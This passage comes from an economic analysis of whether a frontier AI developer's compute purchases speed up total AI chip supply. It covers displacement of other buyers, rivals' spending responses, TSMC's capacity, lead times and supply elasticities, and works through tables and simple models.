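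The chips might not have remained underused without Anthropic. Within weeks, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That is more than twice Anthropic's price per chip. Google may have received newer hardware, but its willingness to pay suggests that SpaceX could have found another customer for Colossus 1. If so, much of the compute Anthropic gained would otherwise have gone to another company, as the fixed-supply argument predicts.

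The effect on Anthropic's training is also uncertain. When it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled some limits on the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and said the new capacity would help paying subscribers. If Anthropic would otherwise have served these customers with chips from Amazon and Google, the rental freed those chips for training. If it would have kept the old limits, the rental let customers use Claude more but didn't affect training. The immediate increase in limits suggests that customers received much of the new capacity, at least initially.

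Over a longer period, rent can pay for new chips. The original agreement was worth $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the $7.7 billion that SpaceX invested in its AI business in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX was already spending at that rate before Anthropic became a tenant, so the rent did not cause the investment, but it made the spending easier to continue. The arrangement has also grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from Anthropic's October filing that the payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and that neither side could give notice before January 2027.

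Anthropic has looked for similar capacity elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* that in July it was in early talks to lease that amount from Meta. Such a lease could affect frontier training quite differently depending on whether Meta gave up chips it used for recommender systems, chips it used to train its own models or chips it had bought to rent out.

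### When frontier developers run out of other people's chips

Frontier developers can only take over compute that others still hold. Epoch AI calls this remaining compute "headroom" and has worked out how long it might last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and exceeding 80% after five.

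The table follows the same scenario with the world's compute set to 100 at the start.

| Year | World | Two developers | Their share | Everyone else | Growth of everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 | – |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 220 | 2.8x |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 580 | 2.6x |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 1,420 | 2.4x |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2,980 | 2.1x |
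| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 3,820 | 1.3x |

At first, the two developers' expansion only slightly slows the growth of other users' compute, which is 2.6x in the second year, compared with 3x for the world as a whole. By the fifth year, other users' compute grows only 1.3x, and in the sixth the two developers would need more chips than the world has.

The real limit would probably come sooner. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to other customers in long-term contracts, so buying it out could be expensive. Rival frontier developers are also expanding. The five largest have 38% of the running stock. If they all quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would hold the entire total in less than three and a half years.

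Once headroom runs out, the leading developers as a group can increase their compute only as fast as the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining growth of 4x a year would then require worldwide capital spending on AI to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The largest cloud companies have recently increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. The supply limit would slow the leading developers unless chips improve much faster than they have so far or AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

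The same concentration would make each leading developer more important to the total. The displacement formula assumes that other buyers make up almost the whole market. If a developer already buys a fraction *m* of all chips, only the remaining 1 − *m* of purchases can adjust to a change in price, and the formula becomes:

share from new production = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *m*) × *d*)

A developer that buys 10% of the world's chips removes 1% of demand if it cuts its purchases by 10%. With the elasticities still at 0.2 and 0.8, other buyers buy most of the chips it gives up, and world production falls by about 0.2%. If the developer buys 40% of the world's chips, the same 10% cut removes 4% of demand. There are fewer other buyers to take its place, so production falls by about 1.2%, which is more than five times the effect for a developer with four times the share.

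The cut would have a larger effect still if the most price-sensitive buyers had already left the market. If the remaining buyers had a demand elasticity of 0.4, the same 10% cut by a developer with a 40% share would reduce world production by about 1.8%.

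## The argument that visible compute use speeds the trend up

The displacement formula assumes that other buyers respond only to the price of chips. People who think a single developer can speed up the trend reject that assumption, because rivals, investors and chip makers may also respond to what the developer achieves.

Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy of setting an example on safety that other companies feel pressure to follow. He says this works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The concession is more credible because it is awkward for Anthropic. However, Amodei doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and he is writing about leadership in general, which can come from better methods as well as from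 more compute. Mowshowitz (2026) is more critical in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as towards better safety practices.

Pilz and colleagues describe a "reinforcing cycle" in which investment pays for larger supercomputers, developers use them to train better models, and those models attract users and more investment. In 2019 the largest AI supercomputers were government machines built for scientific research, and companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in their dataset. By 2025 companies owned about 80%, and their leading machines had grown 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for the public sector. This fits the idea that commercial success attracted investment, since governments had no paying users to finance their expansion. But the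 dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, and a comparison between sectors cannot show how much any single company contributed to the cycle.

### How one developer's success affects its rivals

Training a model on a much larger scale than anyone has tried is a gamble. The first developer to do it pays for the experiment, and the others learn from the result for free. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this demonstration effect to the four-minute mile, which several runners broke soon after the first did. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

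These cases are better evidence that people adopt successful methods than that they spend more on compute as a result. Some developers that followed o1 used several times less training compute than OpenAI. Their work increased total training compute only if they trained these models in addition to what they would have trained anyway, or if the new method led them to buy more chips.

Rivals may also raise their spending just to avoid falling behind. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that a company with no competitors would wait for revenue and better data centre designs, even if it knew AI would be as important as the internet. Cloud companies cannot wait, according to the essay, because "Every time Microsoft escalates, Amazon is motivated to escalate to keep up." Shortages add to the pressure, since a company that delays may find that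 others have taken the land, power and equipment. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly warns that a cloud company that does not invest may lose business customers and its partnerships with model developers.

Executives have expressed the same worry. In July 2024 NBC DFW quoted Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta accepted that companies might be spending billions of dollars more than they needed to. Neither remark shows whether the companies feared their rivals or a shortage of capacity for their own customers.

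A developer that stops improving its models loses customers quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between AI models. A typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The typical model's revenue in dollars fell much less, because total revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold over the same period. Large companies with negotiated contracts also switch less readily than OpenRouter's customers.

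Zhang and colleagues used these data to simulate two competing developers. At low release costs, each released four to six models a year, but would have released only three or four if the two had acted as a cartel to maximise their joint profit. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to release models faster, but not necessarily to buy more chips, because they can build several releases on one large training run.

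### How revenue and orders pay for expansion

Better models also earn money, which a developer can spend on more compute or use to persuade investors that a larger training run will be profitable. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes cloud companies buying shares in developers, which then spend much of the money renting the cloud companies' chips. The cloud companies record the rent as revenue, and the developers' larger training runs help justify a higher share price in the next funding round.

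This arrangement can exaggerate how much customers want AI, because some of the cloud company's revenue began as its own investment. But the cloud company still has to install chips to provide the service, so the arrangement can increase total compute for as long as the cloud company's shareholders and lenders will pay for it. Investors who missed the chance to buy into the leading developer may also fund one of its rivals.

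Large orders affect suppliers more directly. A chip maker that builds a factory for demand that never arrives is left with idle equipment, so it has reason to be cautious. A customer that commits to buying for several years, or pays in advance, takes on some of that risk. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if trends continue, the largest supercomputer of 2030 will contain about two million chips, between 1% and 27% of that year's production. Near the top of that range, a supplier would have to give that one customer's plans a lot of weight when deciding how much to build. If the customer later withdrew, the factory could still make chips for other buyers.

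### What happens if the training run is secret

Only some of these effects require publicity.

| Effect | What others need to know | Effect of keeping the run secret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that scale pays | That the model is better and that compute helped | Largely prevents it |
| Rivals matching spending | That the developer is expanding or winning customers | Weakens it |
| Revenue attracting capital | Investors need to know the revenue | Little, if the developer sells the model |
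| Orders persuading suppliers | The supplier needs to know the size and length of the order | None |

If a developer released a model without disclosing its training compute, rivals could still test the model and estimate its cost. If the developer kept the model for internal use, rivals could not test it, and it would bring in no new sales to attract investors. But the developer's chip orders would still encourage suppliers to expand, and its data centres would still be visible in satellite images.

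Spending can also prompt rivals to respond before anyone has trained a model with the new chips. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on Stargate, its data centre project, and rivals could respond to that figure immediately.

### A simple model of rivals' spending

Suppose each developer spends a base amount that does not depend on its rivals, plus a fraction *b* of its rivals' average spending. Let *A* be the sum of the base amounts and *T* be total spending.

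With *n* developers, each one's spending counts towards the averages that the other *n* − 1 developers look at. Each of those averages divides it by *n* − 1, so adding up all the averages gives *T* again. Total spending is therefore:

*T* = *A* + *b* × *T*

Solving for *T* gives *T* = *A* / (1 − *b*). If one developer raises its base spending by one unit, the total rises by 1 / (1 − *b*) units.

For example, if *b* is 0.5, the total rises by 2. Rivals first respond to the extra unit by spending another 0.5 between them. Everyone then responds to that by spending 0.25 more, then 0.125, and so on. With five developers, the first spends 1.11 units more in the end, and each of the other four spends 0.22 more. The formula holds only if *b* is below 1. Otherwise each round of responses would be at least as large as the previous one, and spending would keep rising until developers ran out of money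 or chips.

The table applies the model to the earlier order for 100,000 H100-equivalents, treating the responses as chip orders. The demand elasticity is 0.8, and the supply elasticity is either 0.2 (slow supply) or 2 (responsive supply).

| *b* | Total extra orders | Extra production, slow supply | Extra production, responsive supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 80,000 | 16,000 | 57,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 71,000 |
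| 0.25 | 133,000 | 27,000 | 95,000 |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 143,000 |
| 0.8 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 357,000 |

All the values of *b* are assumptions. At 0.5, rivals' responses double the extra production, to 40,000 chips with slow supply and about 143,000 with responsive supply. The increase is larger than the developer's order if supply is responsive, but less than half the order if supply is slow. With slow supply, the other 160,000 chips that the competing developers gain come from users outside their group. If supply were completely fixed, imitation would raise the price of chips without adding any.

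Production rises by more than the original order only if *b* exceeds the displaced share of that order, which is 80% with slow supply and 29% with responsive supply. People who agree about how strongly rivals respond may therefore still disagree about a developer's influence, because they disagree about how quickly manufacturers can expand.

An order of this size has a small effect on dates in either case. With 16 million chips running and that stock growing 2.5x a year, adding 143,000 chips brings later milestones forward by about three and a half days, and adding 40,000 brings them forward by one day.

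Imitation also raises the level of spending, but not necessarily its growth rate. If every developer's base spending triples each year and *b* stays at 0.5, total spending triples each year too. Increasing *b* from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the total by 25% once. For growth to stay faster, *b* would have to keep rising or base spending would have to grow faster, perhaps because each success persuaded investors to fund a larger increase the following year.

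### Why the response is hard to measure

To estimate *b*, a researcher would need an event that changed one developer's spending without giving its rivals any other reason to change theirs. A fire at a building site or a refused planning permit might qualify. The researcher could then compare the rivals' later orders with the plans they made before the event.

Ordinary spending figures are much less useful, because companies tend to raise their budgets together. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how much the four largest spenders expect to invest in buildings and equipment. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their plans for the whole of 2026 changed as follows, in billions of dollars:

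| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

Between January and July, Amazon, Google and Meta each raised the midpoint of their plans by 10% or 11%, and Microsoft's figure rose 25% from the January estimate. The companies may have been matching one another, but they may also have seen the same growth in customer demand or expected to pay more for the same chips. In the model, a 10% rise in every base amount raises everyone's spending by 10% whatever the value of *b*.

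Microsoft's reduction in October is closer to what a researcher would want, because the company attributed it to late deliveries of capacity from other firms. If *b* were 0.5 among these four companies, the $5 billion cut would initially have led each of the others to cut about $0.8 billion. Amazon and Google left their plans unchanged, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. This is very weak evidence against imitation, because an effect of $0.8 billion would not show up in ranges $10 billion wide, and rivals had no reason to think that Microsoft wanted less compute.

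### When success has little effect on rivals

A developer's success cannot increase its rivals' spending much if those rivals are already buying all the capacity they can get. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." A company in that position might respond to a rival's new model by signing contracts for later years, but it could do little to expand sooner. Hood's remark also suggests that customer demand drives much of Microsoft's spending. Some of that demand may still come from competition between developers, since developers are among the cloud companies' largest customers.

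Demonstrations also have less effect as more people come to believe that scaling works. Suppose, for illustration, that a much larger training run has an 80% chance of impressive results if scaling works and a 20% chance if it does not. The table shows how a rival's belief that scaling works should change after it sees the outcome.

| Belief before the run | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
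| 30% | 63% | 10% |
| 95% | 99% | 83% |

A success more than doubles the doubtful rival's belief that scaling works but barely changes the confident rival's. Most frontier developers are probably already confident. Epoch AI calls the value of scaling compute the main lesson of the last decade of AI. A success can still have a large effect if it reveals a new way to use compute, as o1 did, because rivals who already believe in larger training runs may not know that the new method works.

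A rival already convinced that large training runs work should learn more from a failure than from another success. However, it can blame a disappointing model on the developer. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but Epoch AI thinks the run was probably inefficient for its size. A competitor could conclude that xAI's methods were poor and still expect its own large run to succeed.

An efficient small model could also lead developers to spend less. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's more speculative figure for OpenAI's o1 is ten times higher. R1's release caused turmoil in the stock market, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft still planned to invest about $325 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg column from early February that Zhang and colleagues cite. By October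 2026 the four companies planned to invest more than twice that amount in 2026.

These figures do not rule out a small reduction, because the companies might have planned even more without DeepSeek. But a large developer has good reasons to keep buying chips after a rival finds a cheaper method. It can use the method too, and as Epoch AI points out, if everyone gains equally from a new technique, a tenfold advantage in compute remains tenfold.

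### When rivals respond by spending less

In the model, *b* is the same for everyone, but a developer that falls behind may decide that catching up is not worth the money. Zhang and colleagues found this in a simulation based on their sales data. A developer with a modest lead over otherwise equal rivals increased its market share from 27% to 46%, while one that fell behind by the same amount dropped to 14% and then invested almost nothing. For such a company *b* would be negative, because a rival's success would lead it to spend less. Meta, however, has built one of the world's largest data centres despite trailing the leading developers. Unlike the developers in the simulation, it has a profitable advertising business to pay for this.

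When *b* is positive, one developer's cutback can also lead others to cut back, which reduces total spending. In Grace's game, a player that expects its rival to hold back may prefer to hold back too. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, reaches the same conclusion about two countries that could each rush to build superintelligent AI, but notes that someone who doubts the danger might rush whatever the other side does. Restraint by one side therefore reduces the other's spending only if the other is worried about the risk or was spending mainly to keep up.

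Investors can also reverse the effect. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion in market value after reporting its results in October 2026. *'The Gang's All Here' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) attributes the fall to Alphabet's heavy spending and says investors rewarded Microsoft for being more restrained. Other causes probably contributed. Chittum reports that Alphabet's revenue and earnings fell short of expectations and growth in its search business had slowed, while Microsoft's results beat forecasts. Microsoft was also spending heavily, with $170 billion planned for the year.

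Amazon is a clearer example of how spending can strain a company's finances. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion over the past year. Its shares fell about 7% after the results, but it kept its plan to invest about $220 billion in 2026.

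## How quickly chip supply responds to demand

The number of new chips that result from a developer's order depends on how fast manufacturers can expand. Within a few months they can do little more than run their existing factories better. Within one to two years they can convert production lines and install more packaging equipment, and after that they can open new factories.

### From chipmaking tools to a running data centre

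An AI chip begins on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines, most of which come from the Dutch company ASML, print circuits on the wafer with light. TSMC uses these machines to make processors for nearly all designers of AI chips. Memory makers separately produce high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to a processor quickly. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer then mounts the processor and its memory close together on a shared base. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS. After testing, the chips go into servers, which go into a data centre with enough power to run them.

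Each stage has its own lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it.

| Stage | Time needed to add capacity |
|---|---|
| Wafer tools for an existing factory | 12–18 months for delivery, about 2 years in all |
| New wafer factory | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to ramp up |
| Advanced packaging | At least 7–9 months for equipment |
| Data centre | 1–2 years, or up to 3 for the largest |
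| Large power plant | 2–3 years |

The figures for wafer tools, data centres and power plants are estimates from an essay by Epoch AI. The factory times come from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted by the industry website SemiWiki. The wait for packaging equipment comes from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Memory makers use similar tools and clean rooms, so a new memory factory probably takes about as long as a new wafer factory.

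Project timelines vary a lot. xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, while Epoch AI puts the lead time of Hyperion, a Meta site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, at four to five years. Companies can also overlap stages, for example by ordering tools while the factory is still under construction.

Since every AI chip needs a processor, memory and a package, the scarcest of the three limits production:

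chips produced = the smallest of (processors, sets of memory, packages)

Suppose manufacturers can make 12 million processors, 11 million sets of memory and 10 million packages a year. They can finish only 10 million chips, because each chip needs all three. Making 20% more processors wouldn't increase output, and making 20% more packages would increase it by only 10%, because there is only enough memory for 11 million chips. Packaging firms can expand faster than wafer factories, but that raises output only until another part becomes scarce.

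### Shortages in late 2026

Manufacturers were short of capacity at almost every stage in the second half of 2026. On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), an analyst said investors assumed that demand for the company's most advanced wafers exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big". The gap had not closed by October. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that Wei could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, since customers were raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

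*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity for its two newest generations of wafers, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, and for CoWoS, its advanced packaging. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said in July that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". TSMC was also short of the machines that test finished chips.

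Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, expected a prolonged shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The effects also reached PC makers and their customers. According to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, TSMC's Wei suggested that PC makers might cope by using less memory and selling machines with lower specifications.

AI data centres need many power-management chips, which manufacturers make with decades-old technology. TSMC reported a shortage of these chips too. An analyst on TSMC's October call said that lasers for data centre networks were also in tight supply.

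**Chipmaking tools.** Wang reports that TSMC's Wei said in June that equipment for advanced chips was in short supply because toolmakers lacked components. In July, the company's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that he foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion plans. Both statements can be true if TSMC had reserved the tools for those plans well in advance. An unexpected order would require a sudden extra expansion, which would still have to wait for tools.

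**Power and data centres.** In January, Wei said on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that wafers, not power, were the bottleneck. Cloud companies had told him that they began arranging their power supply five or six years earlier. By October, TSMC had sent its own staff to check on American data centres and was satisfied with their progress. But Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan that month because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

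### How manufacturers have increased output

TSMC can produce more without a new factory by getting more wafers out of its existing tools, converting equipment from the older 5-nanometre generation to 3-nanometre production, and moving work between generations. In January TSMC said it would rely mainly on such productivity gains in 2026 and 2027.

These measures have had some effect. In January TSMC expected its revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026. By October it expected about 44%, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of that month's earnings call. That is about 11% more revenue than the January forecast implied. Some of the increase may come from higher prices or a more expensive product mix rather than extra wafers, and Wei admits that the company's forecasts tend to be conservative.

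The supply of AI chips can also grow faster than the supply of wafers, because chipmakers can shift factory capacity from other products. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 55% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 32% to 21%. In dollars, revenue from high-performance computing grew about 71% in those nine months and smartphone revenue fell about 9%. Much capacity could still be shifted in 2025, when AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computing in AI data centres, brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue.

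TSMC has also raised its spending on new capacity. It invested $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. For 2026 it planned $52–56 billion in January and $60–64 billion by July. Wei said that the January budget would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because most of the new capacity would arrive in 2028 and 2029. Capacity is also growing more slowly than spending. Wei attributed the July increase partly to higher tool prices, and 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity.

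The clearest sign that TSMC responds to demand is that it keeps adding capacity for 3-nanometre wafers. In the past it usually stopped adding capacity for a chip generation once it had reached its target, but by July 2026 it was planning three additional 3-nanometre factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it announced a fourth, in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, which it expects to start volume production in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, faster than Wei usually says a new factory takes. TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

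Packaging capacity is also growing quickly. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Taiwanese news report, puts CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and says TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) mentions market rumours of at least 200,000 in 2027, which would be growth of about 54% in a year. Other companies are expanding alongside TSMC, and Chen describes orders moving to rival foundries, packaging firms and test companies.

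Even so, packaging capacity is growing more slowly than the total computing power of the chips sold, which has recently grown about 2.5x a year. If CoWoS capacity grows 1.5x a year, computing power per wafer has to rise about 1.7x a year to make up the difference. In January, TSMC forecast similar growth in its AI accelerator revenue, of 55% to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029. So perhaps half of the growth in compute comes from making more chips and half from making better ones. Within a few years, an extra order can speed up only the growth in the number of chips, because TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chip technology and bring it into mass production.

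### Prices and unmet demand

Prices also suggest that supply has been slow to respond. Rents on existing AI chips would normally fall as faster ones come out, but they had risen roughly 30% by May 2026, which is fairly strong evidence of a shortage.

The supply elasticity measures only the additional production that a higher price causes. Chip sales grew 150% a year and rents rose 30%. Dividing the first by the second gives 5, which overstates the elasticity because most of the growth in sales would have happened anyway. Manufacturers had planned the factories years earlier, and chip designers had made each chip faster.

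Suppliers have also raised their prices. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports increases at packaging firms and at foundries that use older technology. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible increase at TSMC. An analyst on TSMC's January call estimated that its average wafer price had risen about 20% in each of the previous two years. Part of that rise came from selling more advanced wafers, and Huang said price increases had only just covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labour.

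TSMC could probably charge much more. If demand exceeds supply by 40%, and the supply and demand elasticities add up to 1, the price would have to rise by about 40% to close the gap. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, has ruled out sudden large increases because they would hurt customers. As a result, some buyers who would pay more have to wait for wafers, and TSMC's prices don't fully reflect how scarce its capacity is.

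Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) looks instead at the text that models produce, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's supply of AI computing power, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. It modelled the time the chips spend on arithmetic and on moving data from memory, then corrected the result with data from 111 test runs. It found that the chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to read before it replies.

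Epoch AI found that capacity to process tokens grows about 3.4x a year, while the number of tokens that Google and the industry as a whole process has grown about 10x a year. It estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. If demand was 4 billion and capacity was 20 billion, demand would catch up in 18 months. For requests of medium length, where capacity was only 6 billion, demand would catch up in less than five months.

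These figures are weaker evidence of a shortage than they appear. The 10x figure counts tokens that companies delivered, so existing chips must have been able to produce them. Companies probably managed this by using smaller and more efficient models. Epoch AI has shown that chip supply cannot meet demand if everyone wants a model as large as Kimi K2.6. Its more direct evidence of a shortage is that Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at busy times of day.

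### Why larger expansions take longer

In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time a developer must wait for it. A developer that needs less than $30 million of computing power can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. At $3 billion the developer needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $10–30 billion it may also need a power plant. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories and take four to five years.

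The figure is rough. Later in the same essay, Epoch AI writes as if its main estimate were eight months per step, and it considers four months plausible.

Longer waits slow growth if investors want to see the results of one expansion before they pay for the next. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing 2.2x a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. If the first tenfold increase took one year longer than that and the second took two years longer, OpenAI would need 8.8 years to grow its compute a hundredfold instead of 5.8. Epoch AI itself projects a longer delay, with a trillion-dollar cluster arriving around 2035 instead of 2030.

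OpenAI's spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI based the 2.2x on the company's spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and OpenAI later expected its compute bill to triple in 2026. The argument could still hold, because OpenAI rents its chips and can grow for a while by taking a larger share of what cloud companies have already built. Epoch AI also expected that developers could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by using more of their compute for training.

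A more basic objection is that long lead times do not slow growth that everyone expected. If cloud companies order power five years ahead and TSMC plans capacity with its customers two to three years ahead, supply can grow quickly every year even though each project takes years. Lead times matter most when demand changes unexpectedly, such as when a single developer decides to buy much more than its suppliers had planned for.

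*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, treats this difficulty as a cost. A small buyer pays about the same price per unit of computing regardless of the amount. An H100 costs about $30,000 and provides roughly 10^18 operations a year per dollar, whether the buyer wants one or ten. For the world as a whole, the cost per unit rises as total investment grows, because the supply chain is hard to expand quickly. Economists call these extra expenses adjustment costs.

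In a made-up example, the world has 100 units of capacity, and each new unit costs $1 billion plus a surcharge of 0.5% for every 1% that capacity grows that year.

| Expansion | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 100 units in one year | $150 billion |
| 200 units in one year | $400 billion |
| 100 units in each of two years | $275 billion |

Adding 200 units in one year costs 45% more than spreading them over two. In a model like this, a sufficiently rich buyer can always expand faster, but in reality no amount of money could get TSMC a new factory next month. Epoch AI similarly criticizes *GATE* for not explicitly modeling such delays, and doubts the model's finding that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately.

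### A plausible range for the supply elasticity

TSMC's budgets and Epoch AI's lead times give a rough idea of the size of the supply elasticity, but they do not measure it. The last column of the table applies the displacement formula with a demand elasticity of 0.8.

| Time after the change in demand | How manufacturers can respond | Supply elasticity | Share of an extra order met by new production |
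|---|---|---|---|
| Less than six months | Running existing factories better | 0–0.1 | 0–11% |
| One to two years | Converting lines, adding packaging and wafer tools | 0.2–0.8 | 20–50% |
| Four years or more | Building new factories | 1–3 | 56–79% |

TSMC's revenue in 2026 is the most useful guide for the middle row. It beat the January forecast by 11%, while rents rose 30%. If the extra revenue came entirely from extra production, and the rise in rents caused all of it, the elasticity over that period would be almost 0.4. The elasticity for wafers is probably lower, because some of the extra revenue had other causes. It may be higher for AI chips, because they took capacity from phones. The upper end of the range allows for the packaging equipment and 3-nanometre factories that TSMC expects to have running by 2028.

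The long-run range is the least certain. TSMC roughly doubled its annual investment between 2024 and 2026, even though Huang says the company's price increases did little more than cover rising costs. Manufacturers that expand this much without a large increase in real prices probably have a supply elasticity above 1. But the elasticity is unlikely to be extremely high, because tools are becoming more expensive as everyone orders them at once.

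These elasticities apply when prices rise until supply matches demand. While TSMC keeps its prices low and customers are waiting, an extra order may only lengthen the queue, and a cancelled one lets the next customer move up. In that case, one developer's decision has almost no immediate effect on production. It can still affect later production if TSMC considers the length of the queue when deciding how much to build.

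The long-run figures also apply only to lasting changes in demand. No manufacturer would build a factory for a single order it could fill before the factory opened. A developer that wants to increase the world's supply of chips has to convince manufacturers that it, or someone else, will still be buying in 2030. Buying fewer chips also reduces supply slowly, because TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and will probably finish most of them even if one large customer leaves.

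## The influence of chip suppliers and governments

The slow growth of AI chip supply leaves a developer with little influence over the total number of chips, but gives the companies that make them more influence. The supplier of the scarcest part of an AI chip largely decides how fast that number can grow.

Suppose again that manufacturers can make 12 million processors, 11 million sets of memory and 10 million packages a year. If the packaging company expands by 5%, manufacturers can make 500,000 more AI chips a year, but the same expansion by the processor maker adds none. The packaging company keeps this influence only until it has expanded by 10%, when memory becomes the limit.

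Any of the three suppliers can also reduce the total. Even a small cut in output by the packaging company would do so, but the processor maker would have to cut its output by more than a sixth.

The part that most limits AI chip production has changed over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production in 2025, while processors did not. By 2026 TSMC's wafers were scarce as well. TSMC makes the wafers and does much of the packaging, so it has a lot of influence when either is the limit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have that influence when memory is scarcest.

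If a supplier permanently raised the output of AI chips by 10%, the compute stock would eventually be 10% larger. That would bring later milestones forward by about five and a half weeks, compared with a few days at most for an extra order of 100,000 chips.

### How TSMC decides what to build

TSMC invested about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then about $30 billion in each of the next two years, before the large increases of 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, enough for at least four more factories, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion. Wei gave no schedule for the new money and said the pace would depend on the market, so TSMC can still slow its spending if demand weakens.

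In October TSMC raised its revenue forecast again but left its 2026 investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It would not give a budget for 2027. Analysts expected about $75 billion on average, according to 张, while Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Informed outsiders therefore think TSMC could reasonably choose budgets that differ by a fifth.

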